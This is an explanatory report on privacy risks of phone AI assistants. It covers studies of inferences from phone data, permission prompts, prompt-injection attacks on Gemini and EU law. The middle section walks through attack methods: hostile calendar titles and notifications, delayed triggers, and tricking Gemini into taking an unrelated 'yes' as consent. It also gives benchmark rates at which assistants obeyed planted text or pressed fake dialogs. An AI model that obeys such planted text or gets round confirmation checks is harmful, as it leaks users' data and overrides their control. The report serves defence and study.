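Radway and colleagues built PRIVA-SEE, an app that asks for common permissions and then shows people what AI models inferred from the data. They recruited 465 American adults through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and paid each $15.

The app uploaded up to 5,000 contacts, up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, the phone's current location, and ten photos. It looked for revealing photos, starting with screenshots, favourites and folders with names such as "private" or "secret". Two open Llama models from Meta then searched the data for sensitive matters such as politics and medical diagnoses. A final step picked the five statements that seemed most likely to be sensitive, specific and accurate, and the participant rated each one.

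Participants rated 48.8 percent of the statements accurate and 16.7 percent somewhat accurate. They rated 13.1 percent somewhat inaccurate and 17.8 percent extremely inaccurate, and were neutral about the rest. About a quarter of the statements concerned location, 17.4 percent money, 8.5 percent medical conditions and 4.5 percent religion. Participants confirmed all of the following examples:

| On the phone | What the model concluded |
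|---|---|
| A calendar entry reading "Happy 2 Months on Concerta" | The owner has ADHD and takes Concerta for it |
| A contact filed under "Pediatric Medical Genetics" | The owner, or someone close to them, has a child with a genetic condition |
| A calendar entry with a name and the word "Ultrasound" | The owner's sister-in-law is pregnant |
| Calendar reminders about instalment payments | The owner may rely on credit |
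| A photo of an insurance card | The owner has a car insurance policy, with its number and dates |

Perhaps a third of the statements the models produced were, or might have been, about someone who had not installed anything and never saw the permission prompt. Family members and relationships came up in 9.6 percent of the statements, children in 2.2 percent and other people in 0.8 percent, with some overlap. Another 23.9 percent were about "you or someone close to you".

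### How far to trust the accuracy figure

The participants judged the accuracy themselves. They are about the best judges of a diagnosis or a pregnancy, but self-rating works badly for vague statements. One PRIVA-SEE result described a suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income who probably had dependents, which fits many Americans. The phrase "you or someone close to you" makes a statement even easier to confirm, since most people know someone with a medical condition.

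Radway and colleagues did not also show participants statements drawn from a stranger's phone, a comparison that could have measured this. If people had rated a third of those statements accurate, the 48.8 percent would look much less impressive.

Some of the hits also required little inference. A policy number on a photographed card is private, but a user who shares the photo could have seen the number as easily as the model did. The Concerta example better illustrates what a permission prompt leaves out, because few people who share a calendar think of it as a medical record.

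Radway and colleagues compare their result with an earlier finding that large data brokers were right 24.4 percent of the time about people's gender and age bracket. The comparison is weak because the brokers answered a fixed question about everyone, while PRIVA-SEE could choose the five things it had the best evidence for.

A third of the errors that participants explained were wrong assumptions about income, often because the model had inferred it from a participant's neighbourhood. Another 11.9 percent were inferences that were true of someone other than the participant. In one case, the models linked a participant to a horse because of a photo that showed the participant's daughter. That inference might still be useful to an advertiser and unwelcome to the daughter.

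Radway and colleagues call their accuracy figures a lower bound, because a large company would have more data, more computing power and better models. They are probably right about what companies could do, especially since the Llama models they used date from 2024. But the percentage itself may not be too low, because a stricter test would have counted fewer of the vague statements as correct.

### Willingness to share, before and after

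Before installing the app, participants rated on a five-point scale how comfortable they would be granting each permission to a social media app such as Facebook or TikTok. They answered again after seeing the inferences, and their comfort fell for all four permissions.

| Permission | Change in log-odds | Odds of a higher comfort rating | Typical participant at least "somewhat comfortable": before | After |
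|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera roll | −1.13 | 68% lower | 52% | 26% |
| Calendar and reminders | −0.82 | 56% lower | 41% | 24% |
| Location | −0.73 | 52% lower | 40% | 24% |
| Contacts | −0.52 | 40% lower | 19% | 12% |

The log-odds are the study's own measure of effect size. The last two columns are calculated from its published coefficients for a participant who gave the inferences average ratings. The chance that such a person would be comfortable sharing their photos roughly halved, which is a large effect.

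The contacts result is less reliable than it looks. Its reported standard error is about 50 times smaller than those for the other permissions, although the same people answered the same question. Something probably went wrong when the software fitted that model.

In the study by Radway and colleagues, comfort fell most among people who found the inferences uncomfortable, and this link is clear for every permission. The paper also reports a larger fall among people who found the inferences accurate, but its tables show that this link could be chance for photos, calendar and location. People tended to be more at ease with accurate statements. They were comfortable 66 percent of the time when a statement was accurate and 27 percent of the time when it was extremely inaccurate. One participant who was "so broke" worried about what the tax authorities or a burglar might do with the claim that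 they were rich.

The change may be smaller than it appears. Participants had spent half an hour with an app about privacy risks, so they could easily guess which answer the researchers expected, and no control group took the same survey without seeing inferences. Just over half said they would handle permissions differently in future, but nobody checked whether they did.

The paid volunteers may also have been less cautious than most people. About half of the eligible people on Prolific never accepted or consented, and those who did were willing to give strangers their contacts and photos for $15. It is some reassurance that the volunteers scored about the same on a standard privacy concern questionnaire as people in earlier studies. Still, willingness to share seems to depend a lot on who is asking and why. All 465 gave their contacts to a university app, but the typical participant had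 only a 19 percent chance of being comfortable giving them to a social media company.

### From a test app to a built-in assistant

A built-in assistant can read far more than PRIVA-SEE did, including messages, email and the screen. Cen and colleagues found that the assistant's screenshots alone can be enough to build a detailed profile. The assistant can also collect data for years, while PRIVA-SEE took a single sample.

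Two differences suggest that the risk from an assistant may be lower. Radway and colleagues told their models to look for sensitive facts, while a user booking a table doesn't ask the assistant to do that. The assistant's maker may also handle the data more strictly than an ordinary app's developer, as Apple promises to do in Private Cloud Compute. Strict handling limits who learns the sensitive facts inferred from the data, but they remain just as easy to infer.

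People may also mind an inference less when the assistant draws it. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their chat histories. Someone who asks for help with a sick note, for instance, may reveal their role at work and how they get on with their manager. Across 215 such inferences, the participants were more curious and interested than distressed.

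Most of them still found at least one inference uncomfortable, either because it was wrong or because it was right and they didn't want the system to have that information. Some wanted to correct or delete the inference, while others were content to leave it as long as nobody else could use it. Even those with strong privacy concerns were generally comfortable with the chatbot's provider making and using inferences, but much less comfortable with advertisers or outside apps doing so.

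This makes it risky to apply the PRIVA-SEE drop directly to Siri AI or Gemini, since Radway and colleagues asked about social media apps. The drop might well be smaller for a phone's own assistant. But 18 regular ChatGPT users are a small sample that is well disposed to the technology, and they were judging conclusions drawn from text they had typed themselves. A phone assistant also reads what other people wrote, and Ana may not share her friend's curiosity about what the assistant can infer.

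### What phone users believe beforehand

Both studies showed people inferences that had already been made. At a permission prompt, users have to imagine what could be inferred, and they are not good at it. In *Beyond PII* (2025), participants read texts and estimated which personal attributes a model could infer from each. Random guessing would have been right 40 percent of the time. Participants were right more than 60 percent of the time for location and relationship status, but only 42 to 50 percent of the time for the other attributes. Occupation was the hardest, and it was also one of the attributes that people underestimated in the screenshot study.

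*Understanding User Privacy Perceptions of GenAI Smartphones*, from April 2026, is the closest research to this subject. It reports interviews with 22 everyday phone users about phones with built-in assistants. The participants used the assistants with a limited understanding of how they worked, and became more worried when they learned the technical details. They objected to collection they couldn't see, insecure storage and weak control over their data.

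The interview itself may have caused some of that worry, because explaining data flows in detail suggests that they deserve attention. The interviews also can't show how common such views are. But in both these interviews and PRIVA-SEE, which used a different method and studied a different kind of product, people liked something they had accepted less after learning how it worked. If they accepted it only because they didn't know how it worked, their acceptance was poor evidence of consent.

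Participants in a follow-up focus group asked for coordinated changes to system-wide controls, the way companies manage data, and the information the phone gives its user. That is a reasonable request, since a Gemini user today has to find separate settings for the screen, notifications and connected apps.

People can consent without full knowledge, as they do when they agree to surgery without knowing how an anaesthetic works. But a surgeon is expected to explain the main risks as well as name the part of the body. A main risk of giving access to a calendar is that it reveals the owner's health, and the ordinary permission prompt doesn't mention this.

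### Ten years of learning and giving up

*From Neglect to Resignation* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that telling people more is the answer. The researchers interviewed 31 smartphone users in China in 2014 and went back to them in 2017, 2020 and 2023. Twenty-five people completed all four rounds, and 20 of those went through the same three stages.

In 2014, most users saw a permission as part of a function, reasoning that an app needed access to their photos to send one. By 2020, advertisements that matched their searches, along with the phone's recording indicators and access logs, had made them suspicious. About two thirds managed their settings more actively, for example by turning off permissions they thought unnecessary. Others searched less freely or used separate accounts for different parts of their lives.

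By 2023, most participants had largely stopped trying to protect their privacy. One had called access to photos and audio reasonable in 2014, was turning off important permissions in 2020, and said in 2023, "now I basically do nothing, because it cannot be solved at all". Another had avoided voice input with AI but started using it because withholding one message seemed to make no difference.

Meng and colleagues argue that this was not indifference, because the participants knew more about data collection than before and still wanted control. But each new layer of tracking made their earlier precautions look useless. They also reconsidered old decisions, such as sharing a contact list to find friends, which they now saw as providing material for a profile.

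Five of the 25 people did not follow this pattern. One never cared about privacy, and one thought from the start that the problem couldn't be solved. The other three were still protecting themselves in 2023, including one whose identity someone had stolen and used to take out a mortgage. Even these three found it a strain, and one felt "one step away from breaking down" from turning permissions off and on.

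The study is limited as evidence about phone assistants. The last interviews took place in 2023, before the assistants described here existed, and participants reported what they believed their phones were doing, which may have been wrong. China's large apps also combine payments, messages and public services, so leaving one is unusually hard. Meng and colleagues think this made the resignation worse, but they expect the combined burden of managing permissions, tracking and AI to arise elsewhere too.

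The finding matters for consent because resigned and willing users both tap "Allow", so a company that counts the taps can't tell them apart.

### Warnings about inferences

Radway and colleagues want permission prompts to state consequences as well as benefits. A location prompt could warn that the app can probably work out where the user lives and works. The reasons developers give in iPhone prompts mostly describe what the user gains.

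The paper's own experiment doesn't show that adding a general sentence to a pop-up would work. Participants changed their minds after reading five statements about their own lives, with the evidence for each. A general sentence is much weaker, and people who want to send a photo may ignore it as quickly as they ignore the rest of the prompt.

Another idea in the same paper is for the phone to preview the inferences before the user grants access, ideally with a model that runs on the device. This is closer to what the participants saw. A preview such as "This calendar suggests that you take medication for ADHD" would be hard to overlook, but it would also put the diagnosis on the screen, where a partner or colleague might read it. A wrong preview could also alarm people needlessly, as nearly a third of the PRIVA-SEE statements were at least somewhat inaccurate.

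Radway and colleagues also suggest that phones scan new data and warn the owner about sensitive items, such as a photo of a medical bill. This would help with permissions that people granted long ago. But it requires another background feature that reads everything, and someone who takes photos daily could get frequent warnings.

### Asking more often

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* why permission prompts suit assistants badly. An ordinary app uses a few resources, and its developer knows in advance which ones. An assistant may need several pieces of data for one request, and which ones may become clear only as it works. Asking at installation is therefore too early, and asking every time defeats the purpose of having an assistant. The restaurant booking could produce separate prompts for the chat, the calendar, the address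 and the card.

More permission prompts don't necessarily lead to better decisions. Wu and colleagues gave 205 people invented situations and asked them to decide which data a future assistant could share. Participants often allowed more data than the task required, or refused data that it did require.

Meng and colleagues propose a card that would appear while an assistant is working and show which data it is using, what it is inferring and how long it will keep the result. The user could switch off a source and run the request again. People would learn far more from this card than from today's prompts, but Meng and colleagues warn that frequent cards could bring back the fatigue they had documented. They want the card to show "unknown" where a company declares nothing, because an operating system can't detect what happens on the company's server.

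Showing people more without letting them act on it could even do harm. The access logs in the Chinese study made people more watchful but gave them no control over what companies later did with the data. Google's planned log of assistant activity could have the same effect if phone owners can read it but not respond to it.

### One grant for one task

Permission could instead cover a single task and expire when the task ends. Meng and colleagues describe keeping work, health and leisure data in separate compartments and opening a temporary connection between them when a task needs it. An assistant arranging a doctor's appointment could then see one free slot in the work calendar but none of the work email. If the user refused access, the assistant would continue with less information.

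This seems the most promising of the proposals that rely on prompts. The user decides with a particular purpose in mind, which is easier to understand than giving permission to read a calendar forever. It would also prevent permission given in September for flight times from covering a message about a hospital in February.

Task-by-task permission is hard to build. If a request is vague, the phone would have to ask again or grant too much access, and a screenshot would still capture more than the one message the user had agreed to share. This kind of permission would therefore work best where apps offer narrow functions, or where a filter first removes the rest of the screenshot. Google's "Allow once" option for Gemini is a partial version because it covers only actions.

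### Letting software decide

Wu and colleagues would have software make most of the permission decisions. They trained a system to predict each person's choices from their earlier decisions and those of similar people. Its predictions were correct 85.1 percent of the time, or 94.4 percent when limited to high-confidence cases. Accuracy was 66.9 percent with no history of the person's decisions, and including their decisions on one to four requests raised it by 10.8 percent.

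People may welcome AI tools that manage their privacy. In *From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026), 116 American participants ranked nine ideas for such tools. The top three all dealt with data that people had already shared, and all were partly or fully automatic. Participants trusted the accuracy of AI more than their own efforts.

That trust doesn't show that the tools would be accurate. At 85.1 percent overall accuracy, about one decision in seven is wrong. The user can retry after a wrong refusal, but a wrong disclosure can't be undone. Wu and colleagues also measured accuracy against people's own choices, which were often too generous or too strict, so a system that matched them perfectly would make the same mistakes faster.

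Automation looks safer if it handles routine data and leaves health, money and other people's messages to the user. Prompts would then be rare enough for people to read. But the user would still rely on software to recognise the sensitive cases, which current filters do unevenly.

Default settings will matter a good deal whichever method phone makers choose. People who have given up on managing their settings, as most participants in the Chinese study had, keep the defaults, so the app-by-app switch that EFF campaigned for does little for them.

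## Hostile text that makes an assistant leak data

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in a message, calendar invitation or web page that the assistant reads while doing something the user asked for. The attack uses access the user has already granted, so no permission prompt alerts the user.

The attack works because the user's request and everything the assistant reads are joined into one sequence of text, and the model can't reliably tell which parts came from whom. Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", explains this in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025).

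### Three conditions for a leak

According to Willison, an attacker can steal data from an assistant that has access to private data, reads content that strangers can write, and can send information out. For example, the web page of the restaurant Ana suggested could contain a hidden instruction to forward her messages. The attack would work only if the assistant could read the chat, read the page and send data out. Removing any one of these abilities would stop it, but would also make the assistant less useful.

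| What the assistant goes without | Why the theft fails | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | There is nothing worth stealing | Finding Ana's suggestion, checking the calendar |
| Content from strangers | The attacker can't reach the model | Help with incoming messages, invitations and web pages |
| A way to send | The attacker never receives the data | Replies, bookings and opening links |

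On a phone, these conditions are hard to keep apart. A calendar is private, but strangers can add to it by sending invitations. Opening a link can also send data, because a web address can include text that the website's server records.

Removing an assistant's ability to send data is probably least limiting for requests such as summarising an inbox, where the user only needs an answer on the screen. Hostile text could still make that answer false.

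### Calendar invitations sent to Gemini

The best-known demonstration on a real product is by Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*. They attacked Gemini's web and mobile apps and Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. Their imagined attacker had a laptop, ordinary computing skills and the victim's email address. Most of the attacks arrived in the title of a calendar invitation, and some in the subject line of an email. They worked roughly like this:

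1. The user asks Gemini about upcoming events.
2. Gemini's calendar component reads the event titles, including the hostile one, and passes them to the main model.
3. The main model accepts the hostile title as an instruction but doesn't act on it yet.
4. The user says something ordinary, such as "thanks", and Gemini then opens a web address, starts an app or operates a device in the user's home.

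The delay bypassed a Google safeguard that stopped hostile text in one component from immediately triggering another. Four of the scenarios exposed data or the user's surroundings.

| What the attacker obtained | How | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Titles of six meetings | Gemini opened a web address containing them | Very high |
| The subject of an email | The same method, starting from a hostile email | Critical |
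| Approximate location | The phone visited the attacker's website, which saw its internet address | High |
| Live video of the user | Gemini opened Zoom and joined the attacker's meeting | Critical |

Opening other apps worked only on Android. In other scenarios, Gemini read abusive text aloud, deleted a calendar event and opened the windows of a flat. Not all 14 scenarios were new demonstrations. Nassi and colleagues relied on someone else's earlier work for the scenario in which disinformation was stored in Gemini's memory, and they argued that an email worm was possible but did not build one.

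Their risk ratings combine the harm an attack could do with how likely it is. They rated ten of the 14 scenarios (71 percent) high or worse, although their abstract gives 73 percent. Their likelihood score measures how easy an attack is, not how common it is. They scored each attack from 0 to 3 on six factors, including equipment, skill and preparation time. Most attacks averaged about 2.5, just above the threshold for "very likely".

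Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. By June, Google had added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of suspicious links, and classifiers trained to spot hostile instructions. Google said it had checked the fixes by rerunning the original attacks with many variations. It also called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working on Google's own product.

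### The user's "yes"

Yair soon found a way past the new defences. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes how he put instructions in messages that Gemini read from the phone's notifications. An attacker could send such a message through any app that shows notifications, including WhatsApp, Signal and the phone's text messaging app.

His first attempts to control other tools failed every time. Through trial and error, he worked out that Google was probably checking whether the user's "yes" made sense as an answer to Gemini's last question. So he made Gemini ask for permission in a form the user couldn't understand or hear, then ask a harmless question aloud. When the user answered the harmless question, Gemini took the answer as consent to the hidden request.

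With this method, Yair opened windows and started a Zoom video stream again. He also saved a false fact in Gemini's long-term memory, which carries over to other devices on the user's account, and scheduled a daily task to read out the user's recent messages. Both attacks had failed in the earlier study. Without using any other tools, he could also make Gemini invent a message, such as a request, and read it to the victim as if it came from a real contact.

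SafeBreach reported this to Google on 17 August 2025, and Google confirmed in November that improved classifiers stopped it. Nassi and colleagues had estimated that getting past their recommended set of defences would take AI expertise, a cluster of powerful processors and several months. Google's defences weren't identical to that set, but one researcher got past them with far fewer resources.

### Success rates by model

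Both studies show that an attack can work on Gemini, but not how often it succeeds. Researchers have measured success rates on test phones, mostly with experimental assistants built from commercial or open models.

In *MobileWorldSafety*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) planted hostile text in 142 tasks across 13 Android apps, in places such as emails, social media posts and calendar entries. They left out safety instructions to see how the models behaved without them. The percentages below exclude runs in which the assistant never reached the hostile text.

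| Model | Obeyed at least partly | Obeyed fully | Resisted and finished the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.9% | 58.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 51.6% | 47.6% | 46.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.2% | 39.0% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 33.3% | 44.2% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | 44.3% | 36.8% | 50.9% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 40.4% | 32.6% | 47.2% |

Requests to disclose sensitive information were among the most successful with most models. Hostile text in results returned by outside tools worked least often.

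Chen and colleagues think the two smallest models look safer mainly because they often failed before reaching the hostile text. The percentages already exclude those runs, so early failures can't be the whole explanation. They could be part of it if the tasks the models failed were also the ones where attacks work best.

Gemini 3 Pro obeyed hostile text at least partly more often than the smaller, less capable Gemini 3 Flash, whether or not Flash reasoned before acting. Flash's rate was 57.9 percent with reasoning and 51.2 percent without.

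The result also depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. In *MobileProbe*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared fixed text from earlier tests with text adapted to each assistant. To adapt the text, they watched the assistant do the task, chose the page where it was most vulnerable, and revised the text after each failure, with at most 15 evaluations per task.

| Assistant | Fixed attack | Adapted attack |
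|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with a second model to find buttons | 8.0% | 86.3% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, a small open model | 34.5% | 85.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro looks much safer than the small model against fixed attacks, but it does no better against adapted ones. A real attacker usually wouldn't know exactly what the victim is about to ask, so 85 percent is closer to what a well-informed attacker could achieve than to the risk from a random message. But an attacker could practice with common requests on their own phone.

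Two other studies suggest that the risk depends only partly on the model. *Not an A11y* (Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that rely on Android's accessibility data. With the model Qwen3.6-35B, attacks succeeded 54.4 percent of the time in one assistant and 15.0 percent in another. With Gemma 4 31B, the figures were 82.2 and 75.0 percent. Most of the attacks tried to make the assistant look up the phone's build number, which is harmless but had nothing to do with the user's request. In one version, the hostile text was in the accessibility data but invisible to a user watching the screen.

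*MIRAGE* (2026) found similar attack success rates across five models, from 23.0 to 30.2 percent. The app and the attacker's goal affected success more than the model did. Attacks worked better in apps with many posts and listings by other people, such as Amazon and Facebook, than in WhatsApp or Telegram.

It is therefore hard to say that newer models resist attacks better. They may be better at ignoring known attacks, as Gemini 3.1 Pro was, but the tests don't show that they are better at ignoring new ones. The tests also don't cover the newest models of late 2026, and the rates can't be applied directly to Gemini or Siri AI as sold, because those products have extra defences around the model.

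### Asking before acting

Asking users to confirm actions helps because they may notice that an action is unrelated to their request. Google requires confirmation for many sensitive operations, and Yair's first attempts failed partly because Gemini didn't act on an unexplained "yes".

Asking for confirmation fails if the user doesn't know what they are approving, as his later attack showed. It can also fail out of habit, because someone who has approved 50 harmless actions is unlikely to read the next prompt closely. None of these attack studies measured how often people approve a hostile action without reading the prompt. But in the permission study by Wu and colleagues, participants often allowed more data than a task needed, even though their only task was to decide what to share.

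The assistant may also approve requests itself. In part of the test by Jin and colleagues, a tampered app displayed a false dialog box, and Gemini 3.1 Pro pressed "Accept" in 88.9 percent of the adapted attacks. A confirmation therefore has to come from the operating system, in a window that the assistant can't operate. It should name the data and the recipient, such as "Send six meeting titles to this website?" Such a message would have made the calendar attack much easier to notice.

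### Limiting what the assistant can reach

Google limits which apps Gemini can enter during automation, which should reduce the damage from an attack. Results from Jin and colleagues give this some support. Adapted attacks succeeded in 89 to 92 percent of tasks involving several apps and 76 to 82 percent of single-app tasks, a useful but modest difference.

One app can meet all three of Willison's conditions. An email app contains private data, receives text from strangers and can send messages, so limiting an assistant to email doesn't stop it from forwarding the inbox.

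Limits on links can fail too. After the first study, Gemini opened only websites classed as safe in Google's safety database. Yair found that a site could get that status just by serving harmless pages for a while, and could then redirect the phone to Zoom. He simulated the redirect on his test phone using his employer's web address.

### Keeping requests apart from content

A more thorough defence would prevent the assistant from ever treating outside text as an instruction. Gemini already kept its components partly separate when Nassi and colleagues attacked it, but the calendar component had to pass its results to the main model, and those results included the hostile event title.

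Nassi and colleagues suggest a stricter rule that would require the user's confirmation before the assistant could start another component after reading outside content. They also suggest running each request twice, with and without the outside content, and asking the user if the resulting actions differ. The comparison would catch many attacks but also interrupt legitimate requests. For example, if someone asks the assistant to add the ingredients in Lisa's email to a shopping list, the actions will differ because the request depends on the email. Nassi and colleagues estimated how much their defences would reduce the risk but didn't test them.

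Aura resisted most attacks when its designers, Zou and colleagues, tested it. That is encouraging, but Gemini 3.1 Pro also did well against fixed attacks before Jin and colleagues adapted them. Aura would need a test against adapted attacks before anyone could rely on the result.

### Filters and warnings

The simplest defence is to warn the model. When Chen and colleagues added an instruction to distrust content found in apps, the attack success rate fell from 51.6 to 37.0 percent for Qwen3.5 and from 57.9 to 41.5 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. But the number of tasks in which the assistant resisted the attack and still failed to do what the user wanted rose from 2 to 20 for Qwen3.5 and from 5 to 19 for Gemini 3 Flash.

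Separate filters check text for hostile instructions before the assistant acts on it. They are one of five layers of defence that Google (2025) lists for Gemini, and they eventually stopped Yair's notification attack. Companies can improve them on their servers without waiting for people to update their phones.

Willison is deeply suspicious of filters sold as catching 95 percent of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, at least one of 20 would succeed about 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, since a filter that catches one message will probably catch similar ones. But attackers can learn from each failure, as Jin and colleagues did.

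Google doesn't expect a permanent fix either. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Combining defences makes sense because they fail in different ways, but removing one of the three conditions is safer for highly sensitive data.

### Demonstrations and known harm

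In these studies, researchers attacked their own accounts or test phones. None of the studies shows that a criminal has used a phone assistant to steal someone's data, and The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone used the notification attack outside research.

Attackers are planting instructions for AI systems on the public web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports on scans by Google and the security company Forcepoint. Google found 32 percent more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several websites, which suggests organised tools. The increase shows growing interest, but not how many attacks succeeded or whether any reached a phone assistant.

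Web scans also can't cover private messages or calendar invitations, and victims may not notice an attack. When adapted attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro stole data or caused an unauthorised action, the assistant still finished the user's task 68.1 percent of the time, counting only tasks it could complete without an attack. A user who got the restaurant booking they asked for would have little reason to check what else the assistant had sent.

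## European and Chinese law on consent and rival assistants

Companies chose to build most of the safeguards described so far, but the law can also impose duties they would rather not have. In the European Union (EU), two kinds of law matter most for phone assistants. Data protection law limits what an assistant may read, while the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, expands what rival assistants can reach by requiring Google and Apple to give them the same access to the phone as their own assistants. China has a data protection law similar to Europe's, but as of March 2026 it had not settled how that law applies to assistants.

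### Who is responsible for reading Ana's message

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost any use of information about an identifiable person. Most of its duties fall on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use the data. Suppose Ana's friend in Berlin asks an assistant to book the restaurant Ana suggested, and the assistant's screenshot also shows Ana's message about her father's hospital appointment.

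The friend probably has no duties under the GDPR, which exempts people who use data for purely personal or household reasons. The Court of Justice of the EU interprets this exemption narrowly. In 2014, it ruled that the exemption did not cover a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. Booking dinner is much more clearly personal, but an estate agent who used the same assistant on clients' messages would lose the exemption.

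The friend's exemption doesn't extend to the companies that supply the assistant.

| Party | Likely role | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's friend | Exempt | Using the assistant for work |
| The assistant's provider | Controller, because it decides what the assistant captures and how long to keep it | Very little, as long as it makes those decisions |
| A separate company running the model | Processor, which may use the data only as the provider instructs | Using the data for its own purposes, such as training |
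| The phone maker | None, if it only sells the phone | Building in the assistant and choosing its permissions or defaults |
| The messaging app | Controller for delivering the message, but not for a capture it had no part in | Offering the assistant a function that returns messages |

The last row relies on an analogy to a 2019 case. The Court held that a website with Facebook's Like button shared responsibility for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it later. A messaging app that lets assistants search its chats similarly chooses to give another company access to data, unlike an app whose screen the assistant reads without the app's help.

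With this many parties, each can plausibly blame another. In a submission to the European Commission, the EU's executive, Apple (2026) cites a March 2026 paper in which a group of UK regulators warns of this "many hands" problem with AI agents.

### A legal basis for the screenshot

A controller needs one of six legal bases to use personal data. For the friend's own data, the provider can rely on the friend's consent or on their contract. Ana has no contract with the provider, and nobody has asked for her consent. The provider will therefore probably rely on legitimate interests, as Google does for other people's data in Gemini. It must show that the interest is genuine, that using the data is necessary for it, and that Ana's own interests don't outweigh it.

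Ana's restaurant suggestion probably passes this test, because she would expect her friend to act on it. The rest of the screenshot is harder to justify, since the booking doesn't need it. The GDPR's data minimisation rule also limits a controller to the data its purpose requires.

A provider could argue that the assistant has to see the screen to find the restaurant. That argument will weaken as filters improve, because the GDPR requires controllers to build data minimisation into their systems, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. Nobody has yet shown that a filter such as CAPED works well on a real phone, so a provider can still argue that hiding the rest of the chat isn't practical.

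The hospital appointment falls under a stricter rule because health is one of the GDPR's special categories of data, along with religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few others. A controller may not process such data unless an exception applies, and legitimate interests isn't one of the exceptions. Explicit consent is one, but it would have to come from Ana's father.

Two judgments of the EU Court of Justice support different answers on how the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies to screenshots. In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. A screenshot fits that description fairly well. But in 2019, the Court held that a search engine, which can't avoid indexing some pages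 with sensitive data, must apply the prohibition only within its powers and capabilities, mainly after someone asks it to remove a link.

An assistant's provider would presumably compare itself to the search engine. The comparison is imperfect because a search engine links to pages that others have published, while the assistant copies a private chat. If applied strictly, the 2023 judgment would make it unlawful to upload many ordinary chat screenshots.

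### Reading data from the phone

The EU's ePrivacy Directive, best known for cookie banners, requires a company to get the user's consent to read information from their device, unless the access is strictly necessary for an online service the user has explicitly requested.

The restaurant booking probably fits the exception. In 2021, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, took the view that a voice assistant can read what it needs to carry out a request without separate consent, but that the provider needs consent to access data for other purposes. By the same reasoning, Google would need consent to take screenshots from the phone to improve its models.

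Background features fit the exception less well. An owner who turned on Magic Cue for flight times has hardly made an explicit request for it to read a message about a hospital five months later. However, under the EDPB's guidance, the rule doesn't apply as long as the information stays on the phone. It may apply once the information, or something derived from it, is sent over a network.

The directive requires the consent of the phone's user, so this rule protects Ana's friend but does nothing for Ana.

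The Commission proposed changes to both laws in November 2025, in the Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would move the rule on reading personal data from devices into the GDPR and confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI systems. It would also add an exception for sensitive data that ends up in an AI system despite the company's efforts to keep it out. That exception would make it easier for a provider to defend collecting the hospital message, but the provider would still have to try to avoid collecting such messages. The changes will take effect only if the European Parliament and the EU's governments adopt them.

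In May 2026, security agencies from Australia, New Zealand, Britain and the United States recommended isolating AI agents and limiting their privileges while they run, according to Apple's submission. This would reduce what a hijacked assistant could reach, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant is allowed to read Ana's message.

### What Google must open on Android

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to "gatekeepers", very large companies whose platforms the Commission has designated as important gateways to customers. Android, iOS and iPadOS are among those platforms. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free access to the operating-system features that its own services use. The gatekeeper may protect the integrity of its system, but only with measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate.

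On 16 July 2026, the Commission set out what this duty means for AI assistants on Android. The decision is legally binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), but it carries no fine because it isn't a finding that Google broke the law. If the Commission later finds that Google has failed to comply with the DMA, it could fine the company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

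The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features that Google must open to rivals. Five of them affect privacy most directly.

| Feature | What a rival assistant could do | Whose agreement the Commission mentions | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| App data stored on the phone | Search data from many apps in one place | The user and the app | Yes |
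| Context-aware intelligence | Use the screen and location to make suggestions without being asked | The user | Yes |
| Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | The user, on the same terms as for Google | No |
| App functions | Send a message or create a note through an app | The user and the app | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate apps in a separate virtual window | The user | Yes |

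The other six cover starting the assistant by button or voice, changing the phone's settings, using AI models on the phone, and running in the background. Google may also require certification for changing settings.

Ambient data needs no certification, which is odd because a live view of the screen could reveal at least as much as app automation does. The table also shows a gap in app developers' control. A messaging app's developer can decline to offer functions or share the app's stored data, but for screen automation the Commission mentions only the user's consent. Unless the app can block screen capture, a rival assistant could read its chats anyway, as Gemini can today.

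Google must make the changes in Android 18 by 1 August 2027. It must first publish draft certification terms by 1 February and start accepting applications by 1 May. Each applicant should get an answer within four weeks. Google has an extra year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

### Apple and Google against the Commission

Apple's submission of 13 May 2026 complained mainly that the Commission's April draft relied almost entirely on user consent. Under the draft, developers could ask for consent inside their own apps and describe their data use "in their own language", and Google was supposed to avoid "unnecessary recurring prompts". The decision applies only to Android, but Apple clearly fears similar rules for the iPhone.

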